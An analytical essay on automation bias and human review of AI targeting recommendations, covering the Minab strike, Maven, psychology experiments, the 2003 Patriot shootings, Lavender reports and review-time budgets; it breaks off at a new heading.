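Lawmakers have repeatedly asked for the findings. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) covered one such demand in July. That month, President Trump told Fox News, "I don't think there can be a conclusive report." In October, Representative Jason Crow asked for a release date, and Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections on 3 November. As of 23 October, the Pentagon had not announced a release date.

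The most important open questions are about how information was handed off. In March, investigators did not yet fully understand how the old data had reached CENTCOM or whether the DIA had newer information that it failed to pass on. The public still doesn't know who bypassed the warnings, whether those warnings appeared beside Maven's recommendation or only in another program, and whether the person who approved the strike knew about them. A good workflow record could quickly answer most of these questions. Investigators may well have one, but if so, the public can't yet read it.

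### The changes to Maven

By September, CENTCOM, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir had made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's summary of Bloomberg's reporting. The system can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts determine whether a building is military or civilian. The military has also added more open-source data on civilian activity and tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

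These changes seem well suited to the Minab error. Comparing the entry with public maps would probably have revealed the school. Flags for inconsistencies should also be more useful than warnings about age. As an invented example, suppose a list has 1,000 targets and 10 are really civilian sites. If an age warning appears on 600 of them, including all 10, fewer than 2% of the warnings are right. If an inconsistency flag catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly marks 5% of the other 990, it appears on about 59 targets, and about 15% of the flags are right. A staff could check 59 targets before the first day of a war. The real rates for Maven are not public, and the advantage of inconsistency flags would shrink if an enemy learned to list its depots online as schools.

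But Maven cannot correct the authoritative database. If it flags a building as a school and an analyst agrees, the official entry can still read "naval facility" until the responsible organisation changes it. Other systems that draw on the database will keep receiving the old label, and Maven may too the next time it builds a list. Much like the analyst's 2019 note, the correction would then be stored in a tool that cannot pass it on.

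The limit is sensible because if Maven could rewrite official entries, a mistake by its models would spread to hundreds of systems, and people might later cite the altered entry as independent confirmation of Maven's finding. It would be safer if each confirmed flag opened a task for the organisation that maintains the entry, and the target stayed off every strike list until a named person there had dealt with it. This would still depend on the DIA and CENTCOM having enough analysts, and on commanders being unable to skip the check when a war is about to start.

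## How far people rely on automated advice

The CENTCOM staff who reportedly trusted Maven too much would have benefited from better records only if they had opened them. Since the 1990s, psychologists have tested how often people check a machine's advice when evidence against it is on the same screen.

### Relying too much and too little

Automation bias leads people to follow a machine when it is wrong. People show the opposite tendency, *algorithm aversion*, when they reject a machine's advice despite good reason to think it more accurate than their own judgement.

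Suppose software labels 100 vehicles in drone video and gets 10 wrong, while an officer working alone would get 20 wrong. An officer who corrects 8 of the software's mistakes but also overrules 7 correct labels ends up with 9 mistakes, only one fewer than by accepting every label. A headquarters that punishes officers only for accepting wrong labels may end up with more mistakes, because officers will start to reject correct labels.

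Automation bias takes two forms. In an *error of commission*, a person acts on wrong advice. For example, the software labels an ambulance as a fuel truck, and an officer approves a strike even though the red crescent on the roof is visible in the video. In an *error of omission*, the software fails to flag something, such as a column of tanks crossing the edge of the frame, and the person misses it too. Omissions are harder for an investigator to find because the workflow record has no entry for an alert that never appeared.

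A mistake alone does not prove bias. An officer may accept a wrong label because the only image is blurred and there is no better evidence.

### The 1999 experiment

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known experiment on both errors in 1999. Skitka describes it in detail in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students flew simulated flights, using a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. There were 100 such events.

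Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned them that the aid could be wrong but said the gauges and map were always right. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction at six others.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |
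| Correct responses to the 88 events that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Events missed, out of the 6 that the aid did not announce | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.9 | – |

Students with the aid did better overall than those without it. They did worse only on the 12 events where the aid failed, getting about 5.6 right, compared with 11.8 for the students without it. Only one student with the aid followed none of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed them all. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) argued that the gap between the groups should cause alarm about cockpit design.

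These figures give a rough estimate of how often an aid can fail before it does more harm than good. This one raised the number of correct responses per event by about 0.13 when it was right and lowered it by about 0.52 when it was wrong. If it fails on a share *p* of events, the gains and losses balance when 0.13 × (1 − *p*) = 0.52 × *p*, or *p* = 0.2, so at these rates an aid that failed on more than a fifth of events would make people perform worse. In practice, people would probably rely less on an aid that failed that often. The estimate also counts all mistakes equally, whereas a commander would give a strike on a school more weight than a minor error.

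The students underestimated the aid, guessing on average that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. A survey of their trust would have suggested healthy scepticism, yet they followed about two-thirds of its wrong instructions. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds. This is a correlation, but it suggests that how people divide the work with a machine may matter as much as how reliable they think it is.

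### Attention and trust

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey proposed an explanation based on attention in their 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*. *Complacency* means checking a machine less than one should because it seems to be working. It appears mainly when people have other work to do, as the students did with the joystick, so it can be a way of rationing attention and not simple laziness. People check less after a long run of correct advice, but their trust drops sharply when they notice a failure and recovers slowly, so the same officer may rely on a system too much one month and too little the next.

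People can fail to take account of contrary evidence because they never look at it, look without taking it in, or notice it and discount it. A provenance record makes the evidence easier to find, which may help someone who would otherwise not look. It will be less help to an officer who opens a drone video while thinking about something else.

John Lee and Katrina See, in *Trust in Automation* (2004), examined what people base their trust on. They identified three kinds of information:

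- *Performance* is what the machine does and how well it has done it so far.
- *Process* is how it works, and whether that method suits the situation.
- *Purpose* is why its designers built it, and whether the present use matches their intention.

An officer who has seen a vehicle detector perform well for months in a desert has good evidence about its performance. Knowing that the detector relies on the contrast between a warm engine and cool ground is evidence about its process, and should lower the officer's trust after a move to a hot city, even before the detector makes any mistakes. A provenance record mostly adds evidence about process, and only for the item in question. It does not show how often similar items have been wrong.

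Lee and See also distinguished calibration from *resolution*, which is how finely a person's trust follows changes in what the machine can do. If an officer gives the same moderate trust to a detector that is 99% accurate by day and 60% accurate at night, that trust may be about right on average but too low by day and too high at night. Reliance also depends on people's workload and their confidence in their own ability.

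### Identifying aircraft with an AI adviser

Most early experiments used small groups and civilian tasks. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. In most rounds they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and the instructions described it as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training. The researchers randomized whether the advice was correct.

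Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the rate depended on their background in AI, measured by an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience. The estimated chance of switching was 20% at the lowest scores, rose to a peak of 25%, and fell to 16% at the highest. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as beginners' overconfidence: people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, those who know a little trust it too readily, and those who know a lot are more selective.

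The pattern fits that account, but the differences are small and few participants were near the top of the scale. Only 25 people in the sample answered both knowledge questions correctly. Switching was also not always a mistake, since the advice was right about half the time. The results for participants who had done badly during practice are more useful. The share of their switches that corrected a mistake was higher among those with more AI background, rising from about 50% to nearly 70%.

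The participants also did little better than chance in practice rounds without a time limit, averaging 2.65 correct answers out of 5 (53%, compared with 50% for guessing). People who are close to guessing are sensible to take advice from an adviser described as well tested. The experiment is therefore better evidence of when people defer to AI than of bias.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the public sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured errors only in the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide.

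The cadets followed wrong AI advice in an estimated 8.3% of cases, and the public did so in 18.2%. The cadets also paid more attention to how well tested the adviser was. They changed their answer in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was described as still in testing, while the public's rates were almost the same (11.7% and 11.4%).

Kahn and colleagues found no difference between cadets and the public in algorithm aversion, which they defined as not switching to the AI's advice when it was right. They counted it in 44.4% of the cadets' rounds with AI advice and 45.1% of the public's. Only about half the advice was right, so these percentages imply that nearly nine in ten people who received right advice kept their first answer. Many of them had presumably answered correctly already, so the true rate of aversion is probably much lower,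 and the two groups may differ after all.

It is not clear why the cadets resisted wrong advice better. They scored higher on AI background, but that score did not predict who would follow wrong advice among all participants. They were also much better at the task, with 77% correct in practice against the public's 52%. The difference in how often the groups followed wrong advice remained after statistically adjusting for both factors. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain it, but they can't separate the effect of that education from differences in who applies to West Point. The public also took the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The cadets followed wrong advice only 20 times in total, so a few more cases would have changed the result noticeably.

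Kahn and colleagues cite the *Vincennes* as a case of algorithm aversion, because the crew acted against correct information from Aegis. "Neglect" may describe this better, since the senior air-defence officer never looked at the altitude on his console and so could not have rejected it.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The Patriot is an American missile system for shooting down aircraft and ballistic missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot units engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles with apparent success. They also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three crew members.

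The Patriot air defense system could run in an automatic mode, in which it fired unless an operator stopped it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an army psychologist who had worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, explains that the designers adapted this mode from Safeguard, a system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Almost anything Safeguard detected there in a nuclear war would be hostile, but Patriot worked at lower altitudes, where airliners and allied jets also flew. In Lee and See's terms, the army had evidence of performance from the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriot seemed to do well against Iraqi missiles, but paid too little attention to purpose.

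Early on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's screen showed it as a radar-homing missile heading straight for the battery. The Patriot crew sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The Tornado did not reply, probably because of a power failure that its crew could not see. The Patriot crew fired, and both men in the Tornado died. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), but less than ten seconds according to Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007).

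Commanders responded by keeping launchers on standby so that someone could check again before the system fired. Days later, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired, and its interceptor hit a US Navy F/A-18.

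The British board of inquiry listed eight contributory factors in the loss of the Tornado. The system's criteria for recognising a missile were too broad because they covered every such missile in the world, not just Iraq's. The battery lacked one set of identification codes, and its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider air picture. The board also blamed training that taught crews to fire early and to believe what the system showed them. With a little more time, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado, because its path was changing.

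The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, examined both shootings and found similar shortfalls: poor electronic identification, weak links between air-defence systems, and a largely automatic way of operating that suited a heavy missile attack but not this war. It counted about 41,000 allied flights and only nine enemy missiles. The two mistaken shootings amount to about one in 20,000 flights, but 2 of the 11 engagements, or 18%. When real threats are this rare, a system can be right about nearly every aircraft and still be wrong in a large share of the cases where it recommends firing. A crew trained to trust it "in general" would have judged its recommendations to fire by the much lower error rate for all flights.

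Hawley (2007) quotes the army's inquiry, which called the system "too lethal" for crews with such limited training and criticised the use of "rote drills" instead of judgement. Hawley agrees that crews relied on the system too much, but traces the problem to designers, trainers and commanders. Earlier tests had shown that the system confused different kinds of aircraft and missiles, but operator training did not include this information.

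Neither shooting is a simple case of automation bias. The crew that shot down the Tornado had little evidence against the computer and had done the check available to them. They trusted it as much because the army had instructed them to as because of a personal failing. The officer in the F/A-18 case either did not know or had forgotten what the launchers would do, and so unintentionally gave an order to fire. Hawley concludes that an automated system operated by an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automatic, even if a person sits at the controls.

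### Experience, warnings and a second reviewer

Studies have found automation bias even among experts. Parasuraman and Manzey describe a simulator study in which every pilot who received a false automated alert to shut down an engine did so. In interviews, the same pilots said they would only reduce the engine's power to idle. Parasuraman and Manzey also cite a 2005 simulation in which experienced air-traffic controllers used software to detect aircraft on a collision course. When the software missed a conflict, far fewer controllers noticed it than when they worked without the software. In medicine, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) found that wrong suggestions from software made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms.

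Experience at a task still helps. The least experienced radiologists seemed the most likely to follow wrong suggestions, and pilots in a 1998 study detected more failures than people who could not fly, although both groups were complacent. Horowitz and Kahn's participants were less likely to follow an AI adviser if they had scored well in practice. Switching rates were over 25% for those who got no practice rounds right and 18% for those who got them all right. But skill at a task is different from experience with a machine that does it. An officer who has watched a reliable system for a thousand hours may be better at recognising tanks but less inclined to check for them personally.

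Warnings have a weaker record. Skitka's students knew that the aid was fallible and the gauges were not, and followed most of its wrong instructions anyway. A follow-up experiment with 144 students tested stronger measures. Some worked alone and some in pairs. Half saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid. In addition, each student received one of three kinds of training:

| Training | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 |
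|---|---|
| Students may check the aid's instructions | 3.84 |
| Students must check the aid's instructions | 3.31 |
| Explanation of automation bias and how to avoid it, with an order to check | 2.59 |

Explaining the bias reduced errors of commission by about a third compared with the first group, but those students still followed more than 40% of the wrong instructions. The explanation had no detectable effect on errors of omission. This difference is plausible because a person can check an instruction when it appears, but must watch constantly to avoid omissions. The word "Verify" had no detectable effect on either type of error. It appeared beside both right and wrong instructions, so the students could not use it to decide which ones to check.

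The same experiment provides the most direct test of whether a second reviewer helps. In each pair, one student flew while the other helped watch the instruments and did multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. Both were responsible for spotting events. Pairs did no better than people working alone. Across the experiment, participants followed wrong instructions 54% of the time on average. If two people independently missed errors at that rate, a pair would follow a wrong instruction only 29% of the time (0.54 × 0.54).

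This result suggests that a headquarters may gain little from putting two officers in front of one screen, particularly if the second has other work. The experiment did not test a separate reviewer who forms a view before seeing the machine's advice, so it is weaker evidence against that arrangement. With 48 pairs and 48 people working alone, it could also have missed a modest benefit from working in pairs.

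People may check automated advice more carefully if they expect to answer for their decisions. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues told some airline pilots in a simulator that they would be accountable for their performance, and found no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable, whatever they had been told, checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful pilots anyway. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick later ran an experiment with students, in which making people accountable for their accuracy or overall performance did reduce errors. An audit might therefore improve checking if officers expect it to examine whether they were right, rather than only whether they filled in the form.

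### From the laboratory to the headquarters

The laboratory tasks differ from work in a headquarters in ways that could overstate or understate the problem. Students earning course credit have little reason to try hard, and nobody dies if they miss a gauge reading, so an officer approving a strike should take more care. But the students' gauges were always right and could be read at a glance, whereas the equivalent check at Minab meant finding a note in an unconnected database or comparing old satellite images. If people often skip a check that takes a second, they are unlikely to do better with one that takes an hour.

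The experiments also used a different type of advice, short instructions and labels that, unlike plans, were clearly right or wrong. A language model can support a bad plan with fluent reasons, and the shortage of time in a real campaign adds to the pressure to accept the machine's recommendation. The experiments on aircraft identification come closest to a military task, but they tested individuals, whereas a headquarters has ranks. A captain who doubts a recommendation may have to contradict a colonel who has accepted it.

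The advice in these experiments was also wrong far more often than a good military system's would be. Skitka's aid failed on 12 of 100 events, and the AI adviser in the aircraft experiments was wrong about half the time. Users of a more reliable system would get less practice at catching mistakes. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

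A more accurate system can still reduce mistakes overall, even if its reviewers become less vigilant. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong, and reviewers catch 60 of those, so 40 get through. After an upgrade only 20 are wrong, but the reviewers have grown used to agreeing and catch just 6, so 14 get through. The reviewers now catch 30% of the system's errors instead of 60%. If an enemy then finds a way to deceive the system, or the war moves to a place where it works badly, more recommendations will be wrong and the reviewers will be out of practice at catching them.

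## Checking recommendations under time pressure

Every check takes staff time, which is limited in any headquarters. If the number of recommendations rises or the number of staff falls, each check has to be shorter, however good the records are. Both seem to have happened in the US military, though the published figures measure different things.

### Tempo and staffing

The Arms Control Association traces the figure of 13,000 targets in 38 days in Iran to a White House statement of 8 April 2026. That is about 340 a day on average, but the first day was far busier. CSIS counts more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or at least one every 86 seconds, and calls this ten times what was possible before Maven.

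The software can produce recommendations faster than that. According to Newswav's *We want to use it for everything*, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said in 2025 that Maven could make 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. That figure was the system's capacity and included targets it dismissed.

Officials have also described how much time the tools save. In May 2026 the Pentagon's AI chief told a House subcommittee that CENTCOM had cut the time needed to synchronise targeting from weeks to hours (Stanley, *Written Statement for the Record*, 2026). Admiral Cooper said in March that AI tools had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds, according to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026). He was talking about sifting data, so this doesn't mean that officers approve strikes in seconds.

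The best-known staffing figure comes from *Building the Tech Coalition*, an August 2024 report by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. It compared about 20 people using Maven in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps with a targeting cell of more than 2,000 in the Iraq War. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* repeats CSET's finding that the smaller team matched the larger one, and adds that the ultimate goal was to help a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. The corps developed its use of Maven in a series of exercises, where targeting errors do not cause deaths.

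Joe O'Callaghan, a retired colonel who led that work, has described a smaller saving. He said Maven let staff plan an operation on the scale of the Iraq War with a tenth of the people, according to Hvylya's *Palantir's Maven System Plans Iraq-Scale Operations With a Fraction of the Staff*, which relays a report from The Economist during the 2026 war. Both figures may be right, because planning a war involves much more than running a targeting cell. But neither figure measures how many people check the software's output.

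### A budget for checking

Suppose 20 reviewers have 24 hours to review 1,000 recommendations, of which 20 are wrong. These numbers are invented, though the number of reviewers is close to the size of the corps's team, and the number of recommendations is close to the number of targets on the first day in Iran. The reviewers have 480 hours between them, or about 29 minutes per recommendation.

A full trace, in which a reviewer follows a recommendation back to its sources and looks for evidence against it, takes two hours. The team can therefore trace 240 recommendations. If it picks them at random, it will find about 5 of the 20 errors (0.24 × 20 = 4.8) and miss the other 15.

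Now give the team a tool that flags 80% of the wrong recommendations and, by mistake, 10% of the sound ones. It flags 16 of the 20 errors and 98 of the 980 sound items, for a total of 114. Tracing them takes 228 hours and reveals all 16 errors. The team then has 252 hours left, which it can use in several ways:

| What the team does | Errors found, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Traces 240 recommendations at random, without the tool | 4.8 |
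| Traces the 114 flagged items and stops | 16 |
| Traces the 114, then 126 of the others at random | 16.6 |
| Traces the 114, then spends 17 minutes on each of the others and catches half of the remaining errors | 18 |

Briefly checking every recommendation can also find more errors than thoroughly checking a few. Without the tool, tracing randomly chosen recommendations finds 24% of the errors, so spending 29 minutes on each recommendation would be better if it found more than that.

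Tracing some unflagged items at random gives the team a chance to notice if the tool starts missing more errors, a benefit the table doesn't show. Suppose an enemy learns how to deceive the tool, and it now catches only 20% of the errors. It flags 4 wrong items and the same 98 sound ones, 102 in total instead of 114. The reviewers' day looks much the same, but they find only 4 errors, fewer than they would by picking items at random. If they spend their spare time tracing random unflagged items, over five similar days they would expect to find about 12 missed errors with the deceived tool, compared with about 3 with a tool that was working normally.

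The example depends on several generous assumptions. It assumes 20 people are on duty around the clock, which takes about 60 people in eight-hour shifts. If the whole team were 20 people, they would have 160 hours, enough to trace 80 of the 114 flagged items and find about 11 errors. The example also assumes that flagged items arrive evenly. If half of them came in during the last four hours, 20 reviewers could trace only 40 of those 57 before the deadline.

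The example also assumes that a full trace always reveals any error. Tracing the sources would probably not have been enough at Minab, so the two hours have to include a search for contrary evidence. If reviewers recognised only three out of four errors, the 16 would fall to 12.

The error rate may be the weakest assumption, because it can change with the place and the season. Newswav reports that US officials told Bloomberg Maven's accuracy could drop below 30% in deserts like those of western Iraq. That figure is for spotting objects and may not apply to the current models, but it suggests how widely accuracy can vary. If 700 of the 1,000 recommendations were wrong, the same tool would flag 590 items, and tracing them would take 1,180 hours. A headquarters should then stop using the recommendations, since no realistic number of reviewers could make them safe.

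Finally, the table counts every error equally. A team short of time would do better to start with the items where a mistake would kill the most civilians, even if the tool gives other items a higher chance of being wrong.

### Planned and fleeting targets

Time is short in the example partly because all the work is done in one day. A *planned target*, such as a bridge or a naval base, may stay on a list for years before anyone attacks it. At two hours per target, twenty people working eight-hour days could trace 1,000 such targets in two and a half weeks. To trace a list of 10,000 once a year, an armed force would need about a dozen full-time analysts (20,000 hours of work, at 1,700 hours per analyst). Each target might really take several times longer, but the staff would still cost little compared with a campaign.

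Checks made before a crisis go out of date, so staff have to check each target again before a strike. The second check can be much shorter if the first was good, because the reviewer only has to find what has changed. At ten minutes each, rechecking 1,000 targets would take 167 of the team's 480 hours. Targets that staff add late, as they reportedly did before the Iran war, still need a full check, just when staff are busiest.

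Deadlines for planned targets are also partly a matter of choice. A commander who has doubts about a building can usually wait, because it will still be there tomorrow. On the first day of a war, waiting can lose the surprise that lets an attacker hit aircraft on the ground or commanders in their offices, but this is a much weaker reason to hurry a strike on an ordinary building.

A *fleeting target*, such as a mobile missile launcher, may be gone in ten minutes. A commander who waits for a two-hour trace of the recommendation has in effect decided to let the launcher go, and it may then fire. Most of the checking has to happen before the launcher appears, and it has to cover the system because the specific case isn't known yet. Staff can measure how often the detector confuses launchers with lorries at night, agree which sensors count as independent, and mark the places where no strike may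 go ahead without a senior officer's approval. During the ten minutes, the officer then has to check only what nobody could have known earlier, above all who is near the launcher.

A headquarters that demands a full trace for both types will lose the launchers. One that gets used to deciding on launchers in ten minutes, and then does the same with buildings, skips checks that it had plenty of time to make.

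### Experiments with deadlines

In *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems* (2004), Mary Cummings, an engineer and former Navy pilot, argued that time pressure can make automation bias worse. She advised against high levels of automation in military command and control, where conditions keep changing and no aid is perfectly reliable. She drew mostly on earlier research and accidents, so the paper does not show how much of the problem comes from time pressure itself.

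Newer experiments have compared people with and without time pressure. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), people solved logic puzzles with help from an AI. Some saw its advice at once, some only after giving their own answer, and some got a mixture. In the second of two experiments, half the participants saw timers on the screen.

Without timers, the three groups were about equally accurate, but those who saw the advice first were quicker and followed more of the wrong advice. With timers, the mixed group was also quicker and followed more of the wrong advice than the group that answered first, and it was the least accurate of the three. Asking reviewers for their own view before showing them the AI's recommendation therefore seems to make them less likely to follow wrong advice, even under time pressure. But if this added five minutes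 to each of the 1,000 recommendations in the example, it would take 83 hours, about a sixth of the budget.

Time pressure had a small effect on specialists' reliance on AI advice in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in images. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI's advice) to 1 (adopting it completely), their average reliance was 0.49 without time pressure and 0.55 with it. If an expert first estimated 40% and the AI advised 60%, the expert's final estimate would be about 50% without time pressure and 51% with it. The experts' confidence hardly changed, so a commander could not have used it to tell that they were relying more on the AI.

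In the same experiment, the experts were more likely to go along with the AI when its wrong estimate matched their own wrong first guess, but this tendency seemed weaker under time pressure. A deadline may therefore increase reliance on the AI on average while reducing this kind of error.

*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) found that time pressure made people less accurate. They seem to have become worse at telling good advice from bad. Participants under time pressure were less likely to keep a right answer when the advice was wrong, and also less likely to give up a wrong answer when the advice was right. The paper attributes the drop in accuracy to heavier reliance on the advice, which fits the first result but not the second, since heavier reliance should have made people more likely to give up a wrong answer when the advice was right.

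Some participants in that experiment stood to lose money for mistakes instead of facing a deadline. They spent 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer on the advice, yet they used the advice less well than people under no pressure. Extra time is evidently not enough if the person is anxious or doesn't know what to look for.

Together, these experiments suggest that deadlines tend to make people somewhat worse at using automated advice, but they do not show a collapse of judgement. The tasks were also short, and no participant had worked a twelve-hour shift or had a superior officer waiting for an answer. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) similarly argues that developers' tests of AI models reveal little about how people and systems behave together in a hurried military hierarchy. Just Security warned in July 2026 that overreliance may get worse in fast-paced operations. This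 is plausible, but there is little direct evidence from real headquarters.

### Reported review times in Gaza

Some of the shortest reported review times come from the war in Gaza. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in +972 Magazine based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They described a system called Lavender, which in the first weeks of the war marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike. Abraham's sources said this check was mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

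One person could check 37,000 names in about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, or in 74,000 hours at two hours each. The short check could catch only one kind of mistake: if Lavender marked a woman, the officers knew it was wrong because the armed groups had no women in their military wings. But the sources also described the system picking out men who shared a militant's name or had been given a militant's old phone, and a reviewer who only confirms the target's sex will approve those.

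Abraham's sources said that the army had checked a sample of several hundred names by hand, found about 90% of them correct, and then allowed officers to rely on the list. This was an advance check of the system, which makes sense for a fleeting launcher. From it, the army could estimate roughly how many names were wrong but not which ones. If the sample was representative and the list held 37,000 names, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. That error rate is a reason to spend more time on each name, particularly as officers reportedly had time to wait for many of these men to go home.

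The Israeli military rejected this account. It said it does not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or to predict whether someone is one, and described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people it may attack. It also said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and the military's own rules.

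These accounts contradict each other on what the system was for. Both could be accurate about review times, since an army's directive can require an independent examination while its officers spend 20 seconds on it. A workflow record showing when each reviewer opened and approved a file would largely settle the question, but Israel has not published one. Nadibaidze and colleagues point out that, without privileged access, it is difficult to identify what part such a system played in any particular attack.

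### The dispute in Congress

Abraham's article became part of the record of a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body in the House of Representatives, held the hearing, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, to examine how military AI affects human rights. The notice lists five witnesses from advocacy groups, research institutes and a university, and none from the Pentagon.

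Witnesses told the commission that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control, Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. One of the five witnesses came from Human Rights Watch, which had already argued in June, in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), that the speed and scale of military AI must stay within what people are mentally able to handle.

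A headquarters could turn this demand into a daily limit on target approvals by dividing the reviewers' hours by the time a proper check takes. In the invented example, the limit would be 240 if every target needed a full trace on the day, and well over 1,000 if the staff had done most of the checking in advance.

Critics of the current approach complain that the person making the final decision may not have enough time to decide well. *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) makes the same point about a bill then before the House, arguing that human control "cannot be reduced to who clicks last". Defenders stress that a person always decides, which the critics can accept without dropping their complaint. Admiral Cooper has promised that humans will always make the final decision on what to shoot, and when. In NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI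 Is Being Used*, Representative Rob Wittman, a Republican on the Armed Services Committee, expressed confidence that a human is involved in the strikes.

A better reply is that fast software can give people more time to think. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* reports that AI's proponents argue these tools may reduce the mental burden on staff. If Palantir's Shyam Sankar is right that one person can now plan 1,000 strikes in four hours, a job that used to take fifty people two weeks, the software frees almost 4,000 working hours. If the other 49 people spent those two weeks checking, each target would get nearly four hours, twice as long as the full trace in the example.

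Commanders can use the time that AI saves to check recommendations, strike more targets or reduce staff. CSIS reports a tenfold rise in first-day targets in Iran, which suggests that much of the time saved there went into striking more targets. If the number of reviewers stayed the same, the time available for each target fell by 90%. The Pentagon could answer the critics by publishing how many people reviewed targets on 28 February and how long they had, but it has not done so.

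The bill that Small Wars Journal discusses, the *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act* (2026), would require commanders using such systems to verify each target with a second source that is not exclusively AI-generated. Two Democrats and a Republican introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. The rule would last five years and exempt missile defence, where there may be only seconds to respond. It would ensure that someone looks beyond the software's output, but not that the second source is reliable. A commander might have satisfied it at Minab by consulting the outdated official entry, because people had written it.

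## Whether showing sources and reasons improves reliance

An officer who has only a few minutes to assess a recommendation must judge it largely by what is on the screen. The proposal would show the recommendation's sources there, and designers often add the software's reasons and confidence level. This information helps only if officers then follow correct recommendations more often or wrong ones less often.

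Many studies instead measure trust, which can rise even as officers accept more of the system's mistakes.

### Measuring appropriate reliance

Reliance is *appropriate* when people follow right advice and reject wrong advice. A simple measure is the share of right recommendations that an officer follows (*r1*) minus the share of wrong ones that the officer follows (*r0*). An officer who follows 90% of each scores zero, because the officer's review does not distinguish right recommendations from wrong ones.

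To see what the gap is worth, let *p* be the share of recommendations that are right and *h* the officer's accuracy when deciding without the advice. The accuracy of the officer and system together is

p[r1 + (1 − r1)h] + (1 − p)(1 − r0)h.

The first half covers cases where the system is right. The officer either follows it, or decides alone and is right with probability *h*. The second half covers cases where the system is wrong, so to be right the officer has to reject the advice and then decide correctly.

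In a hypothetical case, 80% of recommendations are correct (*p* = 0.8) and the officer's own judgement is right 60% of the time (*h* = 0.6). The officer follows 90% of correct recommendations (*r1* = 0.9) and 70% of wrong ones (*r0* = 0.7). Accuracy is then 80.4%, hardly better than the 80% from following every recommendation. If seeing the sources lowers *r1* to 0.88 and *r0* to 0.5, accuracy rises to 82.2%, and the officer follows 10 wrong recommendations in every 100 cases instead of 14.

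The gap is an incomplete measure because a display that makes officers suspicious of everything can widen it and still lower accuracy. With these numbers, losing one percentage point of *r1* lowers accuracy by 0.32 points (0.8 × 0.4), while cutting *r0* by one point raises it by 0.12 points (0.2 × 0.6). Offsetting a one-point loss in *r1* therefore takes a cut of about 2.7 points in *r0*. Rejecting good advice reduces accuracy this much because the system is usually right and the officer is often wrong.

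The formula also assumes that officers judge the system's recommendations equally well whether the case is hard or easy for the system. But the officer and the software may both misread a blurred image.

### Reasons in simulated military tasks

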